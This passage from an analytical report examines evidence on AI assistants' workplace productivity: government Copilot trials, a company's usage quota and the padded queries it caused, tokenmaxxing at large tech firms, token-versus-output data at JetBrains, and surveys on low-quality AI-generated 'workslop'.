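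We would expect this from people who have learned where to pay attention, but it could also come from growing complacency, improvements in the product, or less satisfied users giving up. Neither the comfort ratings nor the approval rates show whether the work was correct. METR's second experiment is better evidence that users learn something, because the developers in it could roughly rank their own tasks by how much AI would help.

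People also learn from experience only about the tasks they try, as Gans's model implies, and they learn less about whether AI saves time than about its errors. A programmer whose code fails a test finds out at once that the AI got it wrong. To find out how long the job would have taken by hand, the programmer would have to do some similar tasks without AI and compare the times.

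## Office trials: government evaluations of AI assistants

Governments that ran office trials of AI in 2024 and early 2025 mostly asked staff to estimate how AI changed the time their work took, instead of timing similar work with and without it. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on language models that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams and also has a chat window. The most informative evaluation is the UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), because its analysts recorded individual tasks and asked whether staff would have done them without Copilot.

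The department had 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For one week in November, licence holders kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. They also interviewed 13 users, heard from six colleagues without licences, and watched 11 people do set tasks.

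### Time saved on each kind of task

Staff also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task without a licence. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. For example, when someone spent 30 minutes generating a picture and then discarded it, the analysts recorded a loss of 30 minutes, even if that person thought making it by hand would have taken two hours. The table shows the average hours saved per task.

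| Task | Times recorded | Staff estimate | Unused outputs counted as losses | Extra tasks also counted as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
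| Slides | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Copilot did best at drafting and summarising. Few people used it for images or scheduling, so the size of the losses on those tasks is uncertain. Staff were satisfied with it in 54% of slide tasks, compared with about 80% for the average kind of task.

In the observed sessions, analysts timed people on made-up tasks, and a grader who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

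| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Each row compares three Copilot users with two or three other people, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. The slides also presented the findings of the spreadsheet analysis, so some of their errors may have come from that analysis. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the diaries, because diary keepers thought Copilot saved them time on data analysis, whereas the observed users were slower and less accurate. The department reports that the sessions and diaries conflicted on spreadsheets and slides, which were half of the tasks it tested, yet it concludes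 that the two showed similar trends and that bias therefore had little effect.

### Extra work created by the tool

The Department for Business and Trade gives two main reasons why some tasks took longer with Copilot: the output was sometimes too poor to use, and staff sometimes did extra tasks only because they had the tool. Similarly, a participant in an earlier experiment used AI "because it was there".

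Poor output explains most of the disappointing result on slides, where the estimated saving fell from 0.8 to 0.3 hours once the analysts allowed for work that staff discarded. Extra work explains most of the fall for data analysis and editing, and both problems reduced the saving for image generation.

Overall, extra tasks reduced the estimated time savings more than unused outputs did. Staff estimates average about 63 minutes saved per task across the 15 kinds of task in the department's table, weighted by how often staff did them. Counting unused outputs as losses reduces this to about 53 minutes, and counting extra tasks as losses reduces it to about 27.

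The last step understates the benefit because it treats all extra work as worthless. An official who uses Copilot to edit a briefing that would otherwise have gone out unedited may have improved it. But the official wouldn't have edited it by hand, so the improvement was presumably worth less than the time that would have taken. If we take the diary estimates at face value, the true benefit is therefore between 27 and 53 minutes per task, depending on how much the extra work was worth, which the department did not estimate.

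### Saved time and productivity

In the diaries, 72% of respondents said they were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% said they were dissatisfied. Yet the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though this does not show that productivity stayed the same. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the analysts collected little data on it, and they had no measurements from before the pilot. The colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement, but there were only six of them.

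Saved time also might not lead to more output. Some interviewees spent it on strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. A walk may be good for the employee and make them like Copilot more, but it doesn't increase the department's output that day. If an official finishes a draft early and then waits a week for approval, the work reaches the public no sooner. A diary also leaves out any time that colleagues spend correcting poor AI work.

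Copilot can help staff in ways that neither measure captures. One user with a hearing disability said it let them relax in meetings because they could quickly catch up on anything they had missed. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend it. An employer could reasonably pay for these benefits even if Copilot saved no time.

### Why the headline results differ

The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in 12 organisations, including the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP also did its own study, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) describes an earlier six-month trial, run in the first half of 2024.

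| Evaluation | Who had Copilot | Who reported | Comparison group | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | Staff who put themselves forward, with about 5,800 licences | 831 users in the final survey | None | About an hour a day saved on three kinds of task |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff | 7,115 users | None | 26 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | 1,713 users and 2,535 non-users | Yes, but not random | 19 minutes a day saved |
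| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, about 30% chosen at random | 300 diary keepers | Only for observed tasks and some interviews | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

The 26-minute figure comes from one survey question. Users chose a band for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. They couldn't establish how people had spent the time they saved. Respondents reported savings even on slides (19 minutes) and scheduling (9 minutes), where the diaries showed either no gain or a loss. Diary keepers had to say whether they had used each output, but people giving a single overall estimate can easily forget the failures.

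The people who answered were probably also keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. About 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, yet only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. If the licence holders who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average saving would fall to about 9 minutes a day. They probably saved something, but less than the respondents did. Microsoft's *AI data drop what happens when you give 20000 people Copilot* nevertheless puts the savings at 1,130 staff-years annually, which requires all 20,000 people to save 26 minutes every working day.

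The Department for Business and Trade chose some participants at random, but this did not solve the problem of self-selection. These staff held about 30% of the licences but returned only 18% of the diaries, so they were about half as likely as volunteers to return one. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but the randomly chosen staff who kept a diary may have been the ones who liked the tool.

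The Department for Work and Pensions made the most serious attempt to compare users of Copilot with non-users. Its analysts surveyed both groups about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, then adjusted for differences in grade, job, age and other characteristics. The estimated saving was 10 minutes before any adjustment and 11 or 12 after most adjustments. It rose to 19 only when the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, which they did because they thought enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks anyway. But staff rated their earlier interest after months of using Copilot, which could have changed how they remembered it.

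The 19 minutes is an average of eight estimates, one for each kind of task, so it is not the total saved in a day. The estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. They add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe because only 30% of users thought Copilot saved them more than an hour. Applying the Government Digital Service's method to the users' answers gives about 37 minutes. The comparison group is an improvement on the other trials, but non-users may have had different work, and their answers were also estimates.

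The Australian Treasury judged Copilot less favourably than the government-wide evaluation did. Across the government, 69% of respondents said Copilot made them faster and 86% wanted to keep it, though only a third used it daily and up to 7% said it added time to some activities. Staff also spent some of the time they saved on checking and editing. At the Treasury, 75% of staff had expected Copilot to help with some of their tasks, but after the trial 59% had found little or no use for it, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found it useful for basic administration but of limited value for complex work, partly because security restrictions limited what it could do.

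Even these modest results may justify buying Copilot licences. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports the Treasury evaluators' calculation that a licence would pay for itself if it saved an official at the APS6 grade 13 minutes a week. They thought a saving of that size was likely but did not measure it. The UK trial's pessimistic figure of 9 minutes a day adds up to more than three times that threshold over a five-day week, provided staff use the time for something useful. Refusing licences because the headline savings are exaggerated could therefore lead to underuse, even though staff would do well not to use Copilot for scheduling.

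### Differences between staff

A tool's usefulness also depends on the user's job. For *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) surveyed Copilot users at Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation, and received 106 responses in late 2024 and 90 the following spring. On a scale from −3 to +3, administrators first rated Copilot's usefulness at 0.94 and scientists at 0.42. By spring the ratings had risen to 1.35 and 1.09, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

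Both groups found Copilot most useful for structured work with text, such as finding information and drafting. They were neutral about using it to create media and saw little use for it in networking. Administrators valued its feedback on their work, but scientists rated this lower in spring than before, probably because useful comments on research require specialist knowledge. The UK interviews suggest a similar divide. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, say staff in human resources and commercial roles may benefit more than those in policy and law.

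Schmidt and colleagues can't tell whether scores rose because the scientists learned where Copilot helped. The two surveys had mostly different respondents, and Microsoft updated the product eight times during the study period.

### Trials with newer models

Models have improved greatly since these trials, but no public-sector trial from 2026 seems to have published results for individual tasks that would overturn the earlier findings. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports on a survey of Japanese government staff about Gennai, their in-house AI service. It found that 71.7% of respondents were satisfied and estimated the average time saving at 1.83 hours a week. That is about 22 minutes a working day, close to the UK figure, which was also a survey estimate. Yet 31.2% of respondents said they rarely or never used Gennai. Some said their work took longer with AI but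 reached a higher standard, which would count as a loss if only time were measured.

Australia began recruiting for a trial of GovAI Chat, which gives staff access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*. GovAI planned to include up to 5,000 staff from April 2026 and to collect feedback through short surveys and design sessions. The feedback could show which tasks staff like using it for, but not how much time it saves them. Official evaluations are also slow to appear. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* was published in September 2026 and covers a trial of a different assistant that ended in March 2025.

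The spreadsheet result is the most likely to be out of date. In the spreadsheet tests described earlier, a recent model did far better than an older one, though it still failed most attempts. A current model should therefore handle a simple analysis like the department's much better than Copilot did in early 2025. Slides and images have probably improved too, which would reduce the time lost to unusable output. But better models won't necessarily reduce the extra work, because staff have more reason to make an unnecessary slide deck when the result looks good.

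## Company records: what happened when employers rewarded AI use

Staff in the government trials didn't have to use Copilot if they found no use for it. Some companies have required employees to use AI, or praised those who used it most. When such a company changes its rules, its records can show which uses depended on the pressure. The most detailed example is a Chinese medical-device company that fined staff for using its AI assistant too little, then halved the amount of use it required.

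### A quota of 200 queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query that employees sent to a company's AI assistant. The company opened the assistant in March 2025 to about 5,000 people in sales, research, technical support and administration. It combined DeepSeek language models with the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, so it was more specialised than a general-purpose chatbot. A salesperson could use it to prepare a customer profile and a pitch for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. Yet only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

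On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if it happened again. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59% had.

Most of those who did use it stopped as soon as they could. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use also rose at the end of the month, when each of the last few workdays accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half. Neither pattern would have appeared if employees had asked for help only when they needed it.

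About 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. That figure probably understates the padding. Gong and colleagues counted a query as a repeat only if it exactly matched one the same person had already sent that month, so changing a single word was enough to avoid detection. They used a language model to judge whether queries were work-related, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. But a question about one of the company's products would count as work even if the employee asked it only to reach 200 queries.

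### Halving the quota

In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced this in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local personnel departments disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 lowered the target immediately, eight did so between August and December, and 15 enforced the target of 200 for the rest of the year.

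This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in branches that lowered the target with the change over the same months in branches that had not:

effect = (after − before, lower target) − (after − before, old target)

Suppose queries per employee fall from 100 to 65 in the branches with the lower target, and from 100 to 95 in the others. Five of the 35-query fall would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of lowering the target is a fall of 30. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had lowered the target. The table gives the real estimates per employee per month.

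| | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Lowering the target cut total use by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Employees also sent 11.5 more queries a month that got the top score for relevance to their jobs.

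Work-related queries changed little on average because two larger changes partly offset each other. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month sent about 20 fewer of these queries after the cut, while everyone else sent about 14 more. The 20 may have been useful queries or filler better disguised as work. The increase among the others is more surprising, since nobody had raised their target. People who had given up on 200 may have thought 100 was worth attempting, and first-time use did rise briefly when branches switched.

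### How much the study shows

Branches did not switch at random, and those that acted quickly on the memo may have been better run in other ways too. Permanent differences of this kind don't bias the result, because the researchers compare each employee with their own earlier months. But something else that changed at the same time as the switch, such as the arrival of a new sales manager, could bias it. Usage and sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, which is reassuring, but there were only four months of earlier data. Most of the branches that switched did so in July, so other events that month could heavily affect the result.

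The result for wasted queries is still convincing. In each branch, the cluster of people at 200 moved to 100 when that branch changed its rule, which is hard to explain by anything but the target. The 90% figure is less certain, because repeated or off-task queries made up about 73% of the fall when the researchers allowed each branch to follow its own trend.

The full rise in sales is harder to believe. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which at two minutes each would have saved them an hour, or less than 1% of their working time. The researchers also measured how sales varied with the number of wasted queries an employee sent, which would predict a rise of only about 0.7%. The quota may also have hurt sales because the rush to meet it came just when staff were trying to close deals, or because the fine annoyed them. The true effect could also be near the bottom of the range.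 The data cover more than 500 salespeople but only eight branches, although leaving out any one branch made little difference.

The study measures performance only by sales, so we don't know whether engineers or administrators did better work after the cut. The researchers also can't tell whether anyone used the assistant's answers. A company with a general-purpose chatbot might get different results, since its staff would have more ways to fill a quota but also more chances to find a good use for it.

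### The rise and retreat of tokenmaxxing

US technology companies more often counted tokens than queries. Their employees called it "tokenmaxxing" when people used as many tokens as possible, usually because heavy use was praised or rewarded. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Huang has a financial interest in heavy use, because Nvidia makes money when other companies use more AI. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, 2026).

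At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reports that their total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The leaderboard came down after the press wrote about it. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, nevertheless publicly defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

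Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether token use affected careers there. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Meta had included token use among hundreds of measures in its performance system and that some staff came to associate high use with good ratings. The article adds that Bosworth had warned staff in April against using AI for its own sake. In September, Meta told engineers in a memo that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people on their contributions, but some employees disagreed.

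Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and staff told the Financial Times that some colleagues ran agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, as reported in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon had said that token use would not count in performance reviews, but employees feared that managers looked at it anyway, according to Fortune, which also drew on the Financial Times. In May, Amazon closed its internal AI leaderboard. Around the same time, senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing*.

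In October, Amazon went further in a memo to its software engineers, which it also published. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" measures that could raise costs and complexity if managers turned them into targets. Terkowitz writes that engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell their manager, because "that is a finding, not a failing". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes this passage and notes that Amazon has not abandoned its usage measures. Terkowitz writes that these measures still correlate well with results, and tells engineers who haven't started using AI in their daily work to do so as soon as possible.

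The public statements are good evidence that both companies came to see token counts as a bad way to judge people. They don't show how much of the earlier use was waste, and the reports of padding come from a few anonymous employees. Usage after the reversals may not show this either, because the tools keep changing. The Chinese business site 财经网 reports in *Meta取消员工AI使用量与绩效挂钩机制* (2026) that Meta staff were testing a new agent that increased token use even though reviews no longer stressed it.

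### Overuse and overspending

AI bills also alarmed companies. Agarwal and colleagues report that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet". By June some companies were capping what each employee could spend. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that Meta was planning limits too.

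A company can run up a large AI bill without overusing the tools. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain gave ABC News the example of a company spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers. Managers may not have planned for the total of $4 million a month, but if a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the spending pays for itself once each developer saves two hours a month. Uber's budget may similarly have run out because the tools were more useful than expected, although its chief operating officer's remark suggests that the company couldn't yet tell.

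Wang also complained that people use Anthropic's expensive Opus models for everything, including emails. This is overspending if the email benefits from AI but a cheaper model would write it equally well. Companies can avoid this by sending easy requests to cheaper models, which some now do automatically. In an extreme case, according to an Axios report cited by Osmonbekov, an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month because it had set no limits. This was a budgeting failure, but we can't say how much of the spending came from overuse without knowing what the staff used Claude for.

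Overuse can also use very few tokens. When an employee at the medical-device company pasted in the same question for the tenth time, the computing cost was probably trivial, and the waste was mostly the employee's time. A spending cap would not have prevented it.

### What an engineer's token use measures

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether token use is related to output when nobody is rewarding token use. They followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026, comparing the tokens their coding agents used with the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) the engineers made. JetBrains had no usage target, so staff had little reason to inflate their token use.

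In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). A manager who ranked these engineers by tokens would therefore learn very little about how much code they wrote.

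One reason is that an agent resends most of the earlier conversation to the model each time an engineer replies, so a long session uses far more tokens than several short ones. In the typical request, the agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Token use also depends on the model, so an engineer could have climbed a leaderboard just by switching models. Engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a new model that arrived partway through the study.

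Much of the use was also for work that doesn't end in a commit. The researchers estimate that up to about two-fifths of tokens did not vary with the week's commits, though only 3% came from heavy use in weeks with no commits. The larger figure includes code review, research and planning, so it is not an estimate of waste. In a separate survey of JetBrains staff, 89% of technical users' evaluations of the agents mentioned uses other than coding. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% of evaluations named experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. Token counts can't show which of this work will prove useful later.

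The study measured work by counting commits, a crude measure that makes the relationship between token use and work look weaker than it is. In weeks with twice the usual commits, token use was about 20% higher. A partial correction raised that to 39%, still far from double. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been testing. And because the engineers chose how much to use the agents, the results don't show what would happen if an employer made them use more. They still cast doubt on Terkowitz's claim of a good correlation, at least for individual engineers. Terkowitz may have meant whole teams, but at JetBrains the relationship was about as weak for teams.

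A spending cap would cut useful work along with waste. It would mostly affect the heaviest third of users, who consumed 79% of the tokens, but a larger share of their use was connected to commits than among lighter users. Agarwal and colleagues suggest first making each request cheaper, for example by shortening the conversation the agent sends back. This also needs testing, because in an experiment they cite, removing 38% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the bill by 7% as the agent took extra steps to look for what was missing.

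### Rewarding tokens or rewarding results

If rewarding token use is a bad idea, an employer could reward finished work instead. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where one language model played an employee and supervised another that did the work. They told some simulated employees to keep the work going and use more tokens, and others to get a correct result as cheaply as possible and then stop. Neither model could see whether an answer had passed the final tests. The table shows the results for repairs to real software.

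| | Told to use more tokens | Told to get results cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| Success, all tasks | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Success, easy tasks | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Success, medium tasks | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Success, hard tasks | 39.8% | 25.0% |

The economical supervisors used less than half as many tokens and succeeded about as often overall, but did much worse on hard tasks. Two of the paper's examples show why, and suggest that a supervisor may not be able to tell whether more checking is needed. In one, the first repair was already correct. The economical supervisor accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the supervisor told to keep going asked for more tests and documentation and used 33,602 tokens to reach a repair that passed the same tests. In the other example, both first repairs were faulty. The economical supervisor approved its repair, but the other asked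 whether older code would still work, which led to a correct version.

A simulation like this can show the effects of a behaviour, because researchers can repeat the same task with everything else held constant, but it can't show that a reward would make people behave that way. Xu and colleagues wrote the behaviour into the instructions, and when they stated only the goal, the difference in efficiency was small enough to be due to chance. The medical-device company's experience is much better evidence of how employees respond to a target.

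The reward that Xu and colleagues propose can also lead to underuse, because it is based on the number of verified results per dollar of computing. Suppose a team solves 48 problems for $10 and could solve 10 more for another $10. The ratio would fall from 4.8 problems per dollar to 2.9, so a team maximising it would stop. If each solution is worth $50, the company would miss a net gain of $490. Where an employer can measure the value of the results, it would do better to reward that value minus the cost.

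### The case for requiring use

The best argument for a mandate is that people may ignore a useful tool if nobody makes them try it. At the medical-device company, 85% of staff ignored the tool for a month, although it could apparently save a salesperson half an hour or more on a single task. Within a month of the mandate, the share who had tried it tripled. Some of these staff would have tried it eventually anyway, and the researchers can't say how many because the mandate applied everywhere at once. But such a sharp jump is hard to explain without the mandate. Training or a demonstration by a colleague might have worked as well, but the company did not test either.

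After the company halved the quota, use for work held up on average, and the lower target did not seem to discourage people from trying the assistant for the first time. This evidence supports Gong and colleagues' advice to adjust a target once its effects are visible, rather than treat the choice as one between a demanding mandate and none. It doesn't show which target is best, or whether useful queries would have continued if the company had dropped the requirement altogether. Under the lower target, 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries, so some people were plainly still using the assistant to meet the quota.

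Employers should also be careful about assuming that people who don't use AI are falling behind. At JetBrains, the 178 engineers with no recorded use of the coding agents had, if anything, made slightly more commits in the preceding weeks than those who used them, though some may have used chatbots that the company didn't track. Amazon's memo describes a sensible way to check. Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz asks managers to look at the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, to learn why the lightest users use AI so little and whether the heaviest users' output has grown with their use.

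## Surveys of workers: poor AI output passed to colleagues

Amazon's managers could look closely at what their heaviest AI users produce and still miss a cost that falls on someone else. If the sender of a document saves S minutes by using a chatbot and each of n recipients spends R extra minutes on the result, then for the organisation:

net saving = S − n × R

Suppose a manager saves 40 minutes by having a chatbot write a project update, but the update is so long and vague that ten readers each need five extra minutes. The organisation loses 10 minutes overall, but the manager would report saving 40, because people asked about their time, like staff in the government trials, count only their own. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, has complained about people passing unreviewed AI output to coworkers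 in this way.

### The workslop survey

The best-known attempt to measure the problem is a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In September 2025 the two labs introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task, so the recipient must repair it. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, each incident took 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level.

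From these times and the workers' own salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker. For an organisation of 10,000 people, that gives:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million a year

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million and calls it a floor, because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff who quit.

The total looks more precise than its inputs are. If $186 were the cost of a single incident, affected workers would earn $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. *Workslop* (2026), a preprint by the same team covering 962 desk workers, reports that recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month. If $186 is the monthly cost, that implies about 1.8 incidents a month and more plausible pay of $55 an hour. But BetterUp also says that 15.4% of all work received is workslop. At 1.8 incidents a month, that would mean each recipient gets only about 11 pieces of work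 a month, which seems too few given that the survey's examples included emails. Respondents may have counted every irritating email when estimating how common workslop was, but only the worst cases when estimating the time lost. They were also recalling a whole month, and METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed even when they had just finished the work.

The wording of the question probably raised the numbers too. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the question, which covered work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, poor or apparently lacking in effort, and which described such work as possibly sounding "different than normal". Respondents had to guess whether AI was involved, and someone who dislikes a memo may be quicker to assume a chatbot wrote it. Collins also points out that about 10% said receiving workslop improved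 their opinion of the sender, which suggests that some people answered carelessly.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in its explanation of workslop as well as in the total. It says that trust within a team reduces workslop by 61%, and ends its summary by offering a product to develop such qualities. A survey taken at one time can't show that trust has this effect, because people who trust their teammates may judge their teammates' work more kindly. The preprint makes the more modest claim that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it and worked for employers that encouraged its use. This fits what happened under usage mandates.

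### Bad work without AI

Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that people wrote useless memos long before chatbots. It adds that the workers reporting the most workslop were in technology, health care and professional services, which include consulting, an industry already known for overwrought slide decks. Collins suggests that people who send AI slop would probably have sent slop anyway, and that the AI version might even be better. The $186 figure counts all the time spent on a bad piece of work as a cost of AI, without subtracting any time the recipient would have spent on bad work anyway.

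One of BetterUp's own researchers has since supplied a comparison. Alex Liebscher told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, that an incident takes about 20 minutes more than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. The other 96 minutes would have gone on the work in any case. If cost rises in proportion to time, the monthly cost due to AI is:

$186 × 20/116 = $32

This calculation is not BetterUp's, and the 20 minutes is presumably the recipients' estimate of how long they would have spent on something they never saw. But the calculation reduces the annual cost for 10,000 staff from $8.9 million to $1.5 million. It also leaves out the sender's time. If AI saved the sender more than 20 minutes, the organisation gained time overall, even though the work was bad.

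Jeffrey Hancock of Stanford, one of the survey's authors, says in Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* that sloppy work before AI took at least a little effort, and that without this limit people can produce useless content very easily. If so, some workslop would never have existed without AI, and the recipient loses the full 116 minutes on it. The table shows how the loss depends on the share of such items, with 20 extra minutes for each of the other items.

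| Share of workslop that would not exist without AI | Extra minutes per incident | Monthly cost per affected worker | Annual cost for 10,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $32 | $1.5 million |
| 25% | 44 | $71 | $3.4 million |
| 50% | 68 | $109 | $5.2 million |
| 100% | 116 | $186 | $8.9 million |

BetterUp's total is therefore right only if nobody would have sent any of these items without AI. The survey data can't show what share would have been sent anyway. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which used the work records of people with access to Microsoft's Copilot, found no change in the number of documents they completed as main editor. That favours the upper rows, but the study involved an early version of Copilot, and a current agent can produce a long report from a one-sentence prompt.

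### Surveys that asked in other ways

Microsoft employees raised the same complaint without being given a definition of workslop. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked them what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of about 990 people who answered, 187 (18.9%) described AI shifting work to the recipient. Some objected to colleagues who answered their questions by pasting them into a chatbot, which the person asking could have done. In another case, a colleague used AI to summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct.

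The 18.9% doesn't measure how many employees this had happened to, because the question was about good manners. Some of the 187 may have been stating a principle, and other respondents may have had the experience without mentioning it. The study is still better evidence than BetterUp's that the complaint is genuine. Respondents chose what to write about, and Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers, sells AI assistants and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

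Agarwal and colleagues report a survey on the drawbacks and benefits of AI at JetBrains, the software company whose token records showed little link with output. Of the 299 respondents, 55% said they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Technical staff who used coding agents said the agents had saved them a median of 10 hours that week. Even if they overstated the saving fivefold, it would still exceed 1.6 hours. However, the two groups were not identical, and both figures are estimates. The 1.6 hours may also overstate the harm, because people would have to read colleagues' work even if it were produced without AI.

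Team leads were more likely than other staff to handle suspected AI material (73% against 50%), but they reported no greater benefit from AI. A company could therefore save time overall while its team leads, who often have the least time to spare, lose some of theirs.

BetterUp's *Workslop*, a later page for Canadian employers, also reports time saved. It draws on a BetterUp survey of nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK, conducted between September 2025 and March 2026. Among leaders, 84% said AI saved them time, by an average of 6.5 hours a week. That is about 28 hours a month, compared with the 3.4 hours that recipients of workslop lost according to the preprint. Leaders may save more time than other staff, so subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give a reliable net gain, but the comparison shows how misleading it is to report only the time lost.

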